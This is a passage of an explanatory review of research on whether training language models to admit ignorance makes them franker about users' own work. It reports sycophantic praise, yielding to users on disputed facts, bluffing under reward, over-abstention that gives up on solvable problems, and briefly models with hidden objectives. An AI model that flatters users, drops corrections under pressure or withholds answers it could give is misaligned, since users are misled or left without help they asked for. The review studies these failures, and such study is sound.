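# Does training a language model to be honest about facts make it honest about the user's own ideas?

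## What honesty about facts and honesty about a user's ideas each require

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People ask them about the world, and also for opinions on their writing, their plans and their beliefs about themselves. Factual honesty means stating what the model has grounds to believe about the world and admitting when it does not know. Social honesty means giving a frank and proportionate judgment of the user's work, plans or self-assessment. Developers work hard on factual honesty, largely by training models not to invent things. Whether that work also makes models franker with users depends on how closely the two kinds of honesty are connected.

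Researchers use the word "honesty" in different ways. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) ties honesty to trust between agents and concludes that the term properly applies only to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons. Most experimenters use it more loosely, for a pattern in a model's outputs. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes flattery and deference as behaviour and assumes no motive, because most experiments cannot reveal one.

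### One business plan in three situations

Suppose a user plans to sell tea by subscription in Britain. Each monthly box will sell for £12 and cost £14 to fill and post, so the business would lose £2 on every box. The plan includes no way to lower the cost and no reason for people to stop buying tea at the supermarket. Suppose also that the British market for tea subscriptions is worth £40 million a year.

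In a **plain question**, such as "How big is the market?", the user asks for a fact without giving a view. The model may never have learnt the figure. Not knowing it isn't a failure of honesty, and the model can abstain, which means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. It fails to be honest when it answers "£65 million" because that sounds about right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to students guessing at hard exam questions. The result is usually called a hallucination, meaning a confident statement that is false or has no basis in what the model knows or in the material it was given. The user has no preferred answer here and would accept £40 million as readily as £65 million.

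A **disputed fact** is a case where the user states a wrong belief or pushes back on a correct answer. For example, the user might misread a table and insist that the market is worth £400 million. A model that would otherwise give the right figure may still agree. This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating the user more than the merits warrant. (Researchers disagree about whether agreement, praise and opinion-following belong together under that name.) But if the user pastes in a sound new survey that puts the market at £400 million, the model should change its answer. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call a reply sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply a worse guide to the truth, for instance by dropping a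 correction or overstating confidence. A change made in response to good evidence doesn't meet the last condition, so it isn't sycophantic.

In a **feedback request**, the user asks the model to judge something they made, plan or believe about themselves, such as whether their plan is good. The model may respond with sycophantic praise, which is praise out of proportion to the quality of the user's contribution. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) includes a scoring guide that helps define "proportion". Praise scores highest when it is specific, rests on evidence, and takes account of how hard the task was and what ability one would expect. Praise that is plausible but slightly overstated scores lower. A reply could credit the user for getting three quotes from suppliers, if the user did, but it would score badly if it called the tea plan "a brilliant business".

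A model can also fail here without exaggerating. It might praise the packaging, call £12 an attractive price for customers, and wish the user luck. Each sentence could be true even though the model never mentions the £2 loss. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues illustrate this kind of dishonesty with an old story about St Athanasius. His persecutors, rowing the other way, failed to recognise him and asked where Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away", and rowed on. He believed what he said and had excellent evidence for it, but he gave his listeners less information than their question called for. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues hold that a speaker owes the listener a contribution that serves the purpose of the conversation, and that true sentences alone may not do that.

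### Accuracy, belief honesty and tact

A model that gives a wrong answer about the tea market may have the wrong belief, or it may have the right belief and state something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases by comparing the truth *T*, the model's belief *B*, and the statement *S* that the model makes under pressure. A model is accurate when *B* matches *T*. By the paper's definition, it lies when *S* differs from *B* in a setting where the statement would mislead someone.

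The researchers find *S* by giving the model a prompt that rewards a false statement. They find *B* by asking about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions to check that the belief is stable. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief, and if the model dodges the question under pressure, they record an evasion. They count neither as a lie. This procedure measures belief honesty, which is whether what a model says under pressure matches what it says when asked neutrally, regardless of whether the neutral answer is true.

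A model can have either belief honesty or accuracy without the other. A model that learnt the figure of £65 million from a bad source and gives it to everyone who asks is belief-honest but inaccurate. It also hallucinates, since its confident statement is false. A model that answers £40 million to a neutral question is accurate, but it is belief-dishonest if it then tells the insistent user £400 million.

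The method suits disputed facts better than feedback. Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude lies of omission and questions of opinion, but feedback on a business plan can easily involve both. They also pressure models in ways other than user disagreement, such as by asking them to draft a misleading press statement.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also argue that a person can say what she believes and still fall short of full honesty. In their invented example, Jeremy asks his friend, Sycophantic Suze, whether music he has composed is ready for a producer. Suze wants so much for him to be happy that, without noticing, she focuses only on what is good in the piece. She comes to believe it is great and tells him so. Yet she would have spotted serious flaws in a stranger's work, and she knows she has this weakness. They fault her because Jeremy would not rely on her opinion for such an important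 decision if he knew how she had formed it. They would find no fault if he had only been curious about her taste in music.

A language model could resemble Suze. It might judge the tea plan more favorably when the user calls it "my plan". What it says would then match what it believes, but both would be too favorable. A neutral question would reveal this only if it also hid whose plan it was.

Tact is a separate matter. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith ask for tactful, caring honesty but forbid even the white lie of praising an unwelcome gift. They want Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". They let the model choose what to emphasise and how to frame it with compassion, but they count selective emphasis as deception when it is meant to create a false impression.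 They also object to deliberately vague answers meant to placate people.

So a reply to the tea seller might begin with the supplier research, state plainly that every box loses £2, and suggest trying a higher price on a few dozen customers before spending anything more. That reply would be warm and frank, while "Fine, go ahead" would be neither. A savage review of a sound plan would also fail at social honesty, since frankness includes giving strengths and faults their proper weight. Li and colleagues likewise do not count a reply as sycophantic just because it is polite, warm or empathetic.

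### How training shapes a model's answers

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum conversations continue. This teaches it about both facts and people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting the next post in a forum discussion requires some model of the participants, including their goals and manners of speaking. A pretrained model has therefore probably learned to continue a conversation in the style of either a flatterer or a hard-headed investor.

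Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as conversations in which the assistant replies as the developer wants. Preference training then uses judgments about which replies are better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combines these steps. After fine-tuning on ideal replies, the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and also whether users like them. OpenAI acknowledges that feedback from users can favour agreeable replies. A trainer can check the market figure against a reference book, but the tea seller's thumbs-up for a review of the plan partly reflects how pleased the seller was.

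### Directions, probes and steering

Researchers can look for evidence about whether two traits are connected both in a model's behaviour and inside the model. As a model reads text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property, such as truth or agreement, varies.

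*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect prompts, label each one according to whether the property is present, run them through the model, and record the activations at the last piece of text in each prompt. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that detects the property from the activations. In the simplest version, they average the activations separately for prompts with and without the property, then subtract one average from the other to get the direction for that property.

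Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour:

h′ = h + αd

Here *h* is the original activation, *d* is the direction scaled to length one, and *α* sets the strength. A positive *α* pushes the model towards the property, and a negative *α* away from it.

A successful probe for "this statement is false" shows that the model's activations carry that information, but the model may not use it when composing a reply. If steering the model by adding the direction changes the reply, the direction has some causal influence. In the tea seller's case, probing could test whether a direction found in false statements about markets also distinguishes flattering reviews from frank ones, and steering along that direction could test whether it makes the model mention the £2 loss in its review.

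### One trait, separate traits or partial overlap

There is a plausible mechanism for the hypothesis that honesty is a single trait. Marks and colleagues argue that training a model on a reply makes the assistant more like a character who would give that reply. A character who admits to not knowing the size of the tea market may well also mention the £2 loss. Askell and Carlsmith report a similar understanding at Anthropic, that training on quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model's sense of what it is.

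But the mechanism does not guarantee the hopeful result, because the same reply can fit several characters. Askell and Carlsmith worry that training a model to always recommend professional help could teach it that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Training a model to say "I don't know" might go wrong in a similar way, since a timid adviser could say it as easily as a candid one. The timid adviser would tell the tea seller only that the plan has strengths and weaknesses. Marks and colleagues' account therefore implies that some trait will spread, but not which trait it will be.

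The rival hypothesis is that the two traits are separate. To answer factual questions well, a model must track the limits of its knowledge, but practising this doesn't teach it to give feedback that the user may dislike. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the company's written rules for model behaviour, gives this view some general support. It states that personality, the expression of uncertainty and other aspects of behaviour often need different training techniques and fail in different ways.

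A middle possibility is that the two kinds of honesty partly overlap. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models represent truth internally in a similar way, with some directions that work across many domains, some that work in only one, and some that work in a few. Honesty may have the same structure, in which case training on plain factual questions could improve some of what honesty about a user's ideas requires, but not all of it.

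| Evidence | One honesty trait | Partial overlap | Separate traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on plain questions | Feedback becomes franker | Feedback improves a little, or only in some respects | Feedback stays as it was |
| Scores across models | Models that seldom hallucinate seldom flatter | A loose link | No link among models of similar ability |
| Probes | A probe for factual falsehood also detects flattery | It detects flattery less well than a purpose-built probe | It does no better than chance |
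| Steering | One direction changes both behaviours | Some directions change both, others only one | Each direction changes one behaviour |

The training experiment addresses the question most directly, but it is easy to misread, because a model that has learnt more about postage costs will write a better review of the tea plan without being any franker. To show that training improved social honesty, an experimenter would have to establish that the model could already identify the £2 loss when asked neutrally, then check whether training made it more likely to tell the user. Scores across models are even weaker evidence, since a developer may have trained the same model against both faults.

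Transfer means that a change trained or measured in one situation also appears in another. If training on plain questions makes a model better at holding to £40 million when the user insists on £400 million, the training has transferred to a situation with social pressure. This does not show that it also transfers to requests for feedback. The disputed figure has a correct value that the model can repeat, whereas "is my plan good?" calls for a judgment of degree about something the user cares about, and the model can please the user by leaving things out.

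Ye and colleagues similarly distinguish sycophancy towards a user's positions from sycophancy towards the user as a person. They argue that a model trained to resist factual pushback may remain highly sycophantic in social and emotional exchanges, and note that research has focused on open agreement with checkable claims. A model could pass every test for that kind of agreement and correct the tea seller's £400 million figure, but still call the plan brilliant.

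## What training against hallucination rewards

A developer who wants a model to stop inventing market figures can change how training scores its answers. Developers usually train with reinforcement learning, the same cycle of attempts, scores and updates used in preference training, but for questions with known answers, a program scores each attempt by comparing it with a reference answer. The simplest scheme gives one point for a match and nothing otherwise. A guess at the size of the British tea market might earn the point, but "I don't know" never does, so the model learns to guess.

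### Making a wrong answer cost more than no answer

Abstention training adds a third outcome. A correct answer earns +1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, where λ is a penalty that the developer chooses. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining always earns 0. Answering is therefore the better choice only if p − λ(1 − p) is greater than 0, which rearranges to

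p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the threshold is 1/2, and with λ = 3 it is 3/4. If the model has a 60% chance of being right about the tea market, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average under λ = 1, so it should answer. Under λ = 3, answering scores 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) connects this idea to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for when a classifier should decline to classify.

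The model doesn't have to do this sum. In a common algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), it writes several answers to the same question, and the update favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose it writes eight replies about the tea market, of which five are right, two are wrong and one is "I don't know", which scores 0. With λ = 1, the scores add up to 3 and the average is 0.375. The abstention scores below that, so the update makes abstaining less likely. With λ = 3, the scores add up to −1 and the average is −0.125. The abstention now scores above the average, so the update makes abstaining more likely. The results differ because five of the seven actual answers were right, or 71%, which lies between the two thresholds.

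Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tried the scheme with λ = 1 on two open models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They trained the models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them with and without retrieved documents. With documents, Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.5% of questions to 19.4%, and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without documents, its wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, and its correct answers fell from 40.1% to 38.7%.

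Wei and colleagues also tested a scheme without the middle score, giving +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. Llama with documents then got more questions right (60.3%), but it was wrong on 39.5% and almost never abstained. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this scheme scores them all the same, so the update doesn't favor abstaining over answering wrongly. When they instead gave half a point for abstaining, Llama abstained on 33.7% of questions instead of 24.0% and gave fewer wrong answers, but its share of correct answers also fell by about six percentage points.

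The improvement carried over to three sets of questions on which the models had not trained. With documents provided, Llama's wrong answers fell from 50.7% to 24.9% on NaturalQuestions, which asks for single facts, and from 49.0% to 14.9% on HotpotQA, which requires combining them. On the harder MuSiQue, wrong answers fell from 73.0% to 15.9%, but correct answers rose only from 12.5% to 15.0%, so most of the gain came from declining to answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and accuracy rose slightly. Wei and colleagues also looked separately at CRAG questions of the form "Which is larger, A or B?", which tend to lead models to guess, and wrong answers there fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. None of these questions includes a user's own opinion, not even the comparisons, which name two candidates without a user who favours one of them.

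### How far the penalty sets the threshold

According to the formula, a larger penalty should make a model more cautious. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested this with a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first told 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that wrong answers would lose points and that they could abstain. Even with a stated penalty of 100, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

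Training worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it gave wrong answers about 15% of the time. With a penalty of λ = 1, that fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With λ = 20, it abstained on everything. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained separately on competition mathematics. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut its wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but it abstained on about a third of the problems.

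To test transfer, they trained on MedMCQA, a set of short medical exam questions, and then tested on MedQA, whose questions are clinical case descriptions about ten times as long.

| Penalty λ | Threshold λ/(1+λ) | MedQA questions answered | Correct, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 5.6% | 85.7% |

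In every row with a penalty, the accuracy of the answers exceeds the threshold, as the formula requires, but coverage falls sharply. A model trained with λ = 10 would need to be right more than 90.9% of the time. None of the medical models managed this, and the one trained with λ = 10 abstained on 99.5% of MedQA questions.

Mohamadi and colleagues also checked whether the model abstained on questions it was likely to get wrong. On the mathematics problems that the λ = 1 model declined, the model trained without a penalty was right only 33.6% of the time, against 88.5% overall. So the λ = 1 model tended to decline harder problems, although about a third of the answers it withheld would have been correct.

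Smaller experiments show how easily the training can go wrong. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that a 2-billion-parameter model abstained on 78% of medical questions when the reward for abstaining was 0, and on all of them when it was 0.3. Reinforcement learning alone never taught the same model to abstain on open-ended mathematics. Before training, the model said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its replies, so the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Training a model to give frank feedback could run into the same obstacle if the model almost never volunteers it.

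"I don't know" also scores 0 whatever the model's reason for saying it. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on the logic puzzles and found that in 59% the model cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long", while in 23% it said the puzzle was too hard. On one puzzle that the model trained without a penalty always solved, the λ = 10 model gave up 72% of the time. The reward would therefore train the timid adviser of the previous section just as readily as the candid one. The prompts in these experiments also told the models that they could abstain, whereas someone asking for an opinion on a tea plan is unlikely to add that frankness is welcome.

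### No checked answer to "Is my plan good?"

The scoring programs in these experiments need a reference answer, and nobody has one for the merits of the tea plan. If a developer added the seller's request to the training set, the program could not reward frankness or penalize flattery. Abstention doesn't suit this request well either, because replying "I don't know" to a plan that loses £2 on every box would be evasive. Mohamadi and colleagues leave tasks without exact verification to future work.

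Parts of a review do have checkable answers. The £2 loss follows from two numbers in the plan, so a program could reward a reply that reports it. Praise is harder to check, because a program can confirm a particular flaw but not that a plan has none. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this problem by asking models whether a short Python function was correct. A model earned *r* points for answering "buggy" if it also gave an input on which the function failed, and *b* points for answering "correct", with no check.

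Suppose a model is rewarded *r* for proving a fault in a buggy function and *b* for a false all-clear. If it finds a valid failing input with probability *p*, the honest verdict earns *pr* on average, so honesty should survive training when *pr* > *b*. One of the code models had a *p* of 0.735 before training, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that began above this threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly every time. But a large reward for proven faults produced the opposite error. When *pr* was three times *b*, two code models recognised correct functions as correct only 45% and 52% of the time. A developer who rewarded a model for finding flaws in business plans might similarly get a savage review of a sound plan.

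That would be training on feedback, though, and the present question concerns training on facts. Practice on market figures can change a review of the tea plan only through features of the model that both tasks use. Bottman and Oblomkov write down a standard approximation for this kind of spillover:

change in xⱼ ≈ η × Σᵢ Pᵢ ⟨∇xᵢ, ∇xⱼ⟩

Here *xⱼ* measures how strongly the model leans towards a particular verdict on item *j*, *Pᵢ* is the push that training gives on item *i*, and η is the step size. The term in angle brackets measures how far the two verdicts depend on the same weights in the same way. If it is zero, training on *i* does not change the verdict on *j*, and if it is negative, training on *i* moves that verdict in the wrong direction. If *i* is admitting ignorance of the tea market and *j* is telling the seller about the £2 loss, the effect of training the first on the second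 depends on the size and sign of that term, which these experiments do not measure.

Training against hallucination might also make a model more honest about a user's ideas, because a model that has become better at judging its own confidence could use that skill to decide how strongly to word a criticism. But answering plain questions gives the model no practice at telling people what they don't want to hear. Ying and colleagues found similarly mixed results inside one model. Probes trained on sycophantic falsehoods failed on ordinary ones, but a probe trained on all the domains together worked across them.

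Removing false statements would not remove the danger. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes simulated conversations with a chatbot that sticks to facts but is sycophantic. Once the sycophancy setting reached 0.2, even simulated users who knew about the sycophancy spiralled into false beliefs more often than with an impartial chatbot.

### The pull of preference training

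Preference training does score replies to feedback requests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) presents a two-step theory of how a small bias in raters' comparisons of replies can grow during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

First, the developer turns comparisons into numerical rewards. Under the widely used Bradley-Terry model, if raters prefer reply A to reply B with probability *P*, then the difference between the two rewards is ln(P / (1 − P)). Second, the developer trains the model to earn a high reward while charging it for drifting away from its original behaviour. The regularisation strength sets the size of that charge. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by

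exp(reward / regularisation strength)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

In an invented example, raters compare an inflated review of the tea plan with a frank one and prefer the inflated one 55% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. With a regularisation strength of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of inflated praise by exp(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4. If the original model inflated 30% of its reviews, its odds of doing so rise from 0.43 (0.3 / 0.7) to about 3.2, so the trained model inflates about 76% of its reviews. The raters' slight preference has become the model's usual behaviour, whereas with a strength of 1 it would have raised the share of inflated reviews only from 30% to 34%.

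The result also depends on how often the original model inflates its reviews. A model that started at 1% would reach only about 7% at a strength of 0.1. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about facts. If the original model is confident in its knowledge whatever the user says, training has little to amplify. This suggests that factual training could help indirectly, by giving the model firmer knowledge and so making it less likely to agree with a false claim. It is less clear that this would help with praise, because a model can detect a flaw and still leave it out of its review.

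The strength of training can reverse the result. Suppose that one in ten inflated reviews is so effusive that raters choose the frank one 99% of the time, while the split for the others remains 55 to 45. Frank reviews now earn a higher reward on average (0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.28), and gentle training makes inflated praise slightly rarer. But at a strength of 0.1, training eliminates the effusive reviews and makes the subtler ones much more common, so inflated praise still rises to about 74%.

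To find out how often real rewards favour agreement with the user, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they used publicly available reward models to score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreement received the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies per prompt grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

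These experiments cover disputed facts. The mathematics applies to any property that a reply either has or lacks, including inflated praise. However, the 55% in the example is invented, and the reward gap for real feedback could be larger, smaller or negative. The theory also assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation. Under these assumptions, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest reward deduction that would stop the amplification, which in the simple example is about 0.20 points for every inflated review. Applying it requires a reliable detector of inflated praise, and how well such training against sycophancy generalises is a separate question.

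### Where sycophancy enters during training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. If it were, models should become much more sycophantic during it. They tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. The first of their three tests measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The second measures how often it shares the opinions of a user who has described their views on politics, philosophy or AI research. The third, ELEPHANT, scores replies to people seeking advice or describing their own conduct, and counts how often the model validates them, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

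| Test | Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning on example replies | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed facts | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
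| Advice (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

(The figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.)

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the advice test, the closest to feedback requests, the large jump had already happened by the end of fine-tuning on example replies. Yang and colleagues also looked for a sycophancy direction in each model's activations and measured how strongly the training data expressed it. Individual preference examples were not consistently more sycophantic than fine-tuning examples. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four most sycophantic datasets for each model were all fine-tuning sets.

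This weakens the case that preferences are to blame, but doesn't refute it. Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the example replies. Raters' tastes may therefore have entered the small models one stage earlier, through the text they learned to imitate. The results are also compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which predicts amplification only where the reward favours agreement. They found that it did so on a minority of prompts, so one would expect roughly this mixture of rises and falls.

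Part of the disagreement about origins comes from how researchers measure yielding. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a model changes its answer when the user's influence exceeds the lead the model had given its own answer. Training can widen that lead without reducing the user's influence, so the model changes its answer less often. They used multiple-choice questions to measure the lead and the influence separately in 13 versions of models from five training lineages.

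They found that every purely pretrained model already leaned towards an answer that someone endorsed in the prompt, and did so more strongly when the endorsement came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Backing down in conversation came later. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version dropped them more often than the pretrained model it came from. In Yang and colleagues' test, by contrast, pretrained models backed down a great deal. The users in that test made escalating rebuttals with justifications and citations, which may explain much of the difference, since an argument can change a model's answer when a bare objection does not.

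Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They showed each one a short moral account, such as a person putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, inserted a verdict as the assistant's earlier answer, and then had the user disagree. In most lineages, models already yielded to the user before post-training, which then raised or lowered the average rate of yielding. In OLMo 3, yielding rose sharply when the developers added instruction-style data midway through pretraining. An opposing opinion increased the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points before the data was added and by 59 points 2,000 steps later.

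The averages hid a different pattern in the individual cases. Which moral accounts a finished model yielded on depended mostly on its own post-training. For Tülu 3, predicting those cases from the version produced by its own preference stage removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting them from a model with the same pretrained base but different post-training removed only 19%. Two models with similar average scores can therefore yield on quite different questions. Since even verdicts of one kind don't all change together, a good average on disputed facts may be poor evidence about feedback.

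### The missing direct test

No published study since mid-2025 appears to have trained a model for factual honesty and then scored its feedback on users' own work. The closest evidence is a by-product of Yang and colleagues' measurements. After preference training, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through a last stage of reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Scores on the advice test barely moved, from 87.9 to 86.8 for OLMo 3 and from 73.7 to 74.0 for Tülu 3. Rewarding checkable success therefore did not make either model noticeably franker, and OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5. But this kind of training does not normally reward a model for admitting ignorance, and the advice test does not include reviews of anything the user has made. The result counts against automatic transfer from accuracy training, but it is weaker evidence about training models to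 abstain when they don't know.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports a more hopeful result from a related area. Models trained to admit their own mistakes also became more willing to reveal hidden objectives, in situations quite unlike the training examples, which suggests that honest admission generalizes to some extent. But part of the effect may have come from the models becoming less obedient to instructions to keep the objective secret. Confessing one's own fault is also easier to connect with admitting ignorance than with finding fault in someone else's plan.

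Work in the reverse direction is inconclusive. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model rewarded for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Its confidence became a slightly worse guide to its accuracy, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Before training, the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, so longer or harsher training might have had more effect.

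Changing a model's persona is a quicker way to compare the two behaviours than retraining it, though it is a weaker intervention. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a strongly sycophantic persona greatly changed how the assistant handled disputed facts but barely changed how it judged people's work. After users pushed back, 8.7% of its factual answers were correct, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary assistant. Both became more positive about users' arguments, mathematical work and poems at similarly high rates when the users said they liked the work.

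## How models compare on factual tests and on feedback to users

If honesty is a single trait, models that seldom invent facts should also seldom flatter. One could check this by giving many models both factual questions and requests for feedback, then comparing how they rank on each, but researchers have rarely given the same models both. Most have studied disputed facts instead. Of the 70 papers on sycophancy that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement with checkable claims, only 12 with open praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and one with the subtler habit of lowering standards for the user. Any comparison therefore has to combine results from quite different tests.

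### How tests of frankness work

With no reference answer for a review of the tea plan, researchers need something else to compare it with.

One solution is to measure how much more a model favours an idea when the prompt credits it to the user instead of someone else. *Syco-bench* does this in one of its four tests, which measures attribution bias. If a model gave the tea plan 8 out of 10 as the user's own and 6 out of 10 as a stranger's, the two-point gap would be bias, regardless of how good the plan was. The other tests measure whether a model sides with the user in an argument with a friend, whether its position follows the user's, and whether it plays along with delusional statements.

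Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, used a similar control for disputed facts. They told a model that the user and a friend had a bet, for instance over whether Everest or Kilimanjaro is taller, and asked who had won. The user was right in exactly half of the prompts, so an unbiased model would name the user half the time even if it made mistakes. The order of the two claims also mattered. In bets between two friends, where the user had no stake, a Gemini model and a Mistral model named the second friend too often, by 6.95% and 3.11%. In a test that always put the user's view last, this bias would have looked like sycophancy.

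Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare models with people in *ELEPHANT*, the advice test that Yang and colleagues also used. They borrow the idea of "face", a person's desired self-image in a social encounter, and define social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much. GPT-4o checks each reply for three features: validating the user, avoiding clear guidance and accepting the user's framing. A model's score for each feature is the share of its replies with that feature minus the share of human replies with it, so a model that scores zero shows the feature as often as people do.

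None of the 11 models came close to zero overall. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, the models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for humans. They avoided direct guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for humans, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where readers had decided they had. Across the advice requests and these posts, models protected the user's face about 45 percentage points more often than humans did.

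That gap is partly a difference in manners. A reply that begins "It's understandable that you feel upset" counts as validation even if it goes on to tell the user plainly that they were wrong, while Reddit commenters can be blunt to the point of rudeness. Cheng and colleagues treat the human replies as a practical baseline, not an ideal. The scores for avoiding guidance and accepting the user's framing are closer measures of social honesty than the validation score is. The prompts concern personal dilemmas and conduct, so the test covers judgments about the user but not reviews of the user's work.

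*Sycophantic Praise* deals with work more directly, by comparing the praise in a reply with what the contribution deserved. The method adds up the strength of every sentence of praise, then estimates how much praise was warranted:

performance gap = quality of the contribution − expected ability of the user

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

The more someone's work exceeds what was expected of them, the more praise it warrants, up to a limit. "Great work!" can suit a five-year-old who solves a simple sum but be excessive for an engineer, who is expected to solve it. The quality score comes from existing tests. A correct answer in mathematics scores 1 and an incorrect one 0, while moral reasoning is marked against a rubric.

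By this measure, praise was excessive in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Adding "What do you think?" to an otherwise identical message raised Qwen's rate from 20.4% to 37.7% and Claude's from 10.0% to 13.9%. The tea seller, who asks outright whether the plan is good, is therefore more likely to get excessive praise than someone who only describes a plan.

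The formula never penalises a reply for praising too little, so a model that harshly criticised every plan would get a perfect score. Tests of disputed facts can guard against the equivalent problem by scoring models on accepting correct suggestions as well as resisting wrong ones, as Sinha does in *SycoBench-600*. A full test of social honesty would also have to include good work and check that the model recognised it.

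### Weak links between the rankings

*Syco-bench* found large differences between models on each of its four tests, but scores on one test were only weakly related to scores on the others. A model's tendency to favour the user's ideas did not reliably predict whether it would take the user's side against a friend. According to the benchmark's commentary, the tests may capture fairly independent aspects of sycophancy, or some of them may not measure it very well.

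A standard formula from psychological testing shows why the second explanation is hard to dismiss:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

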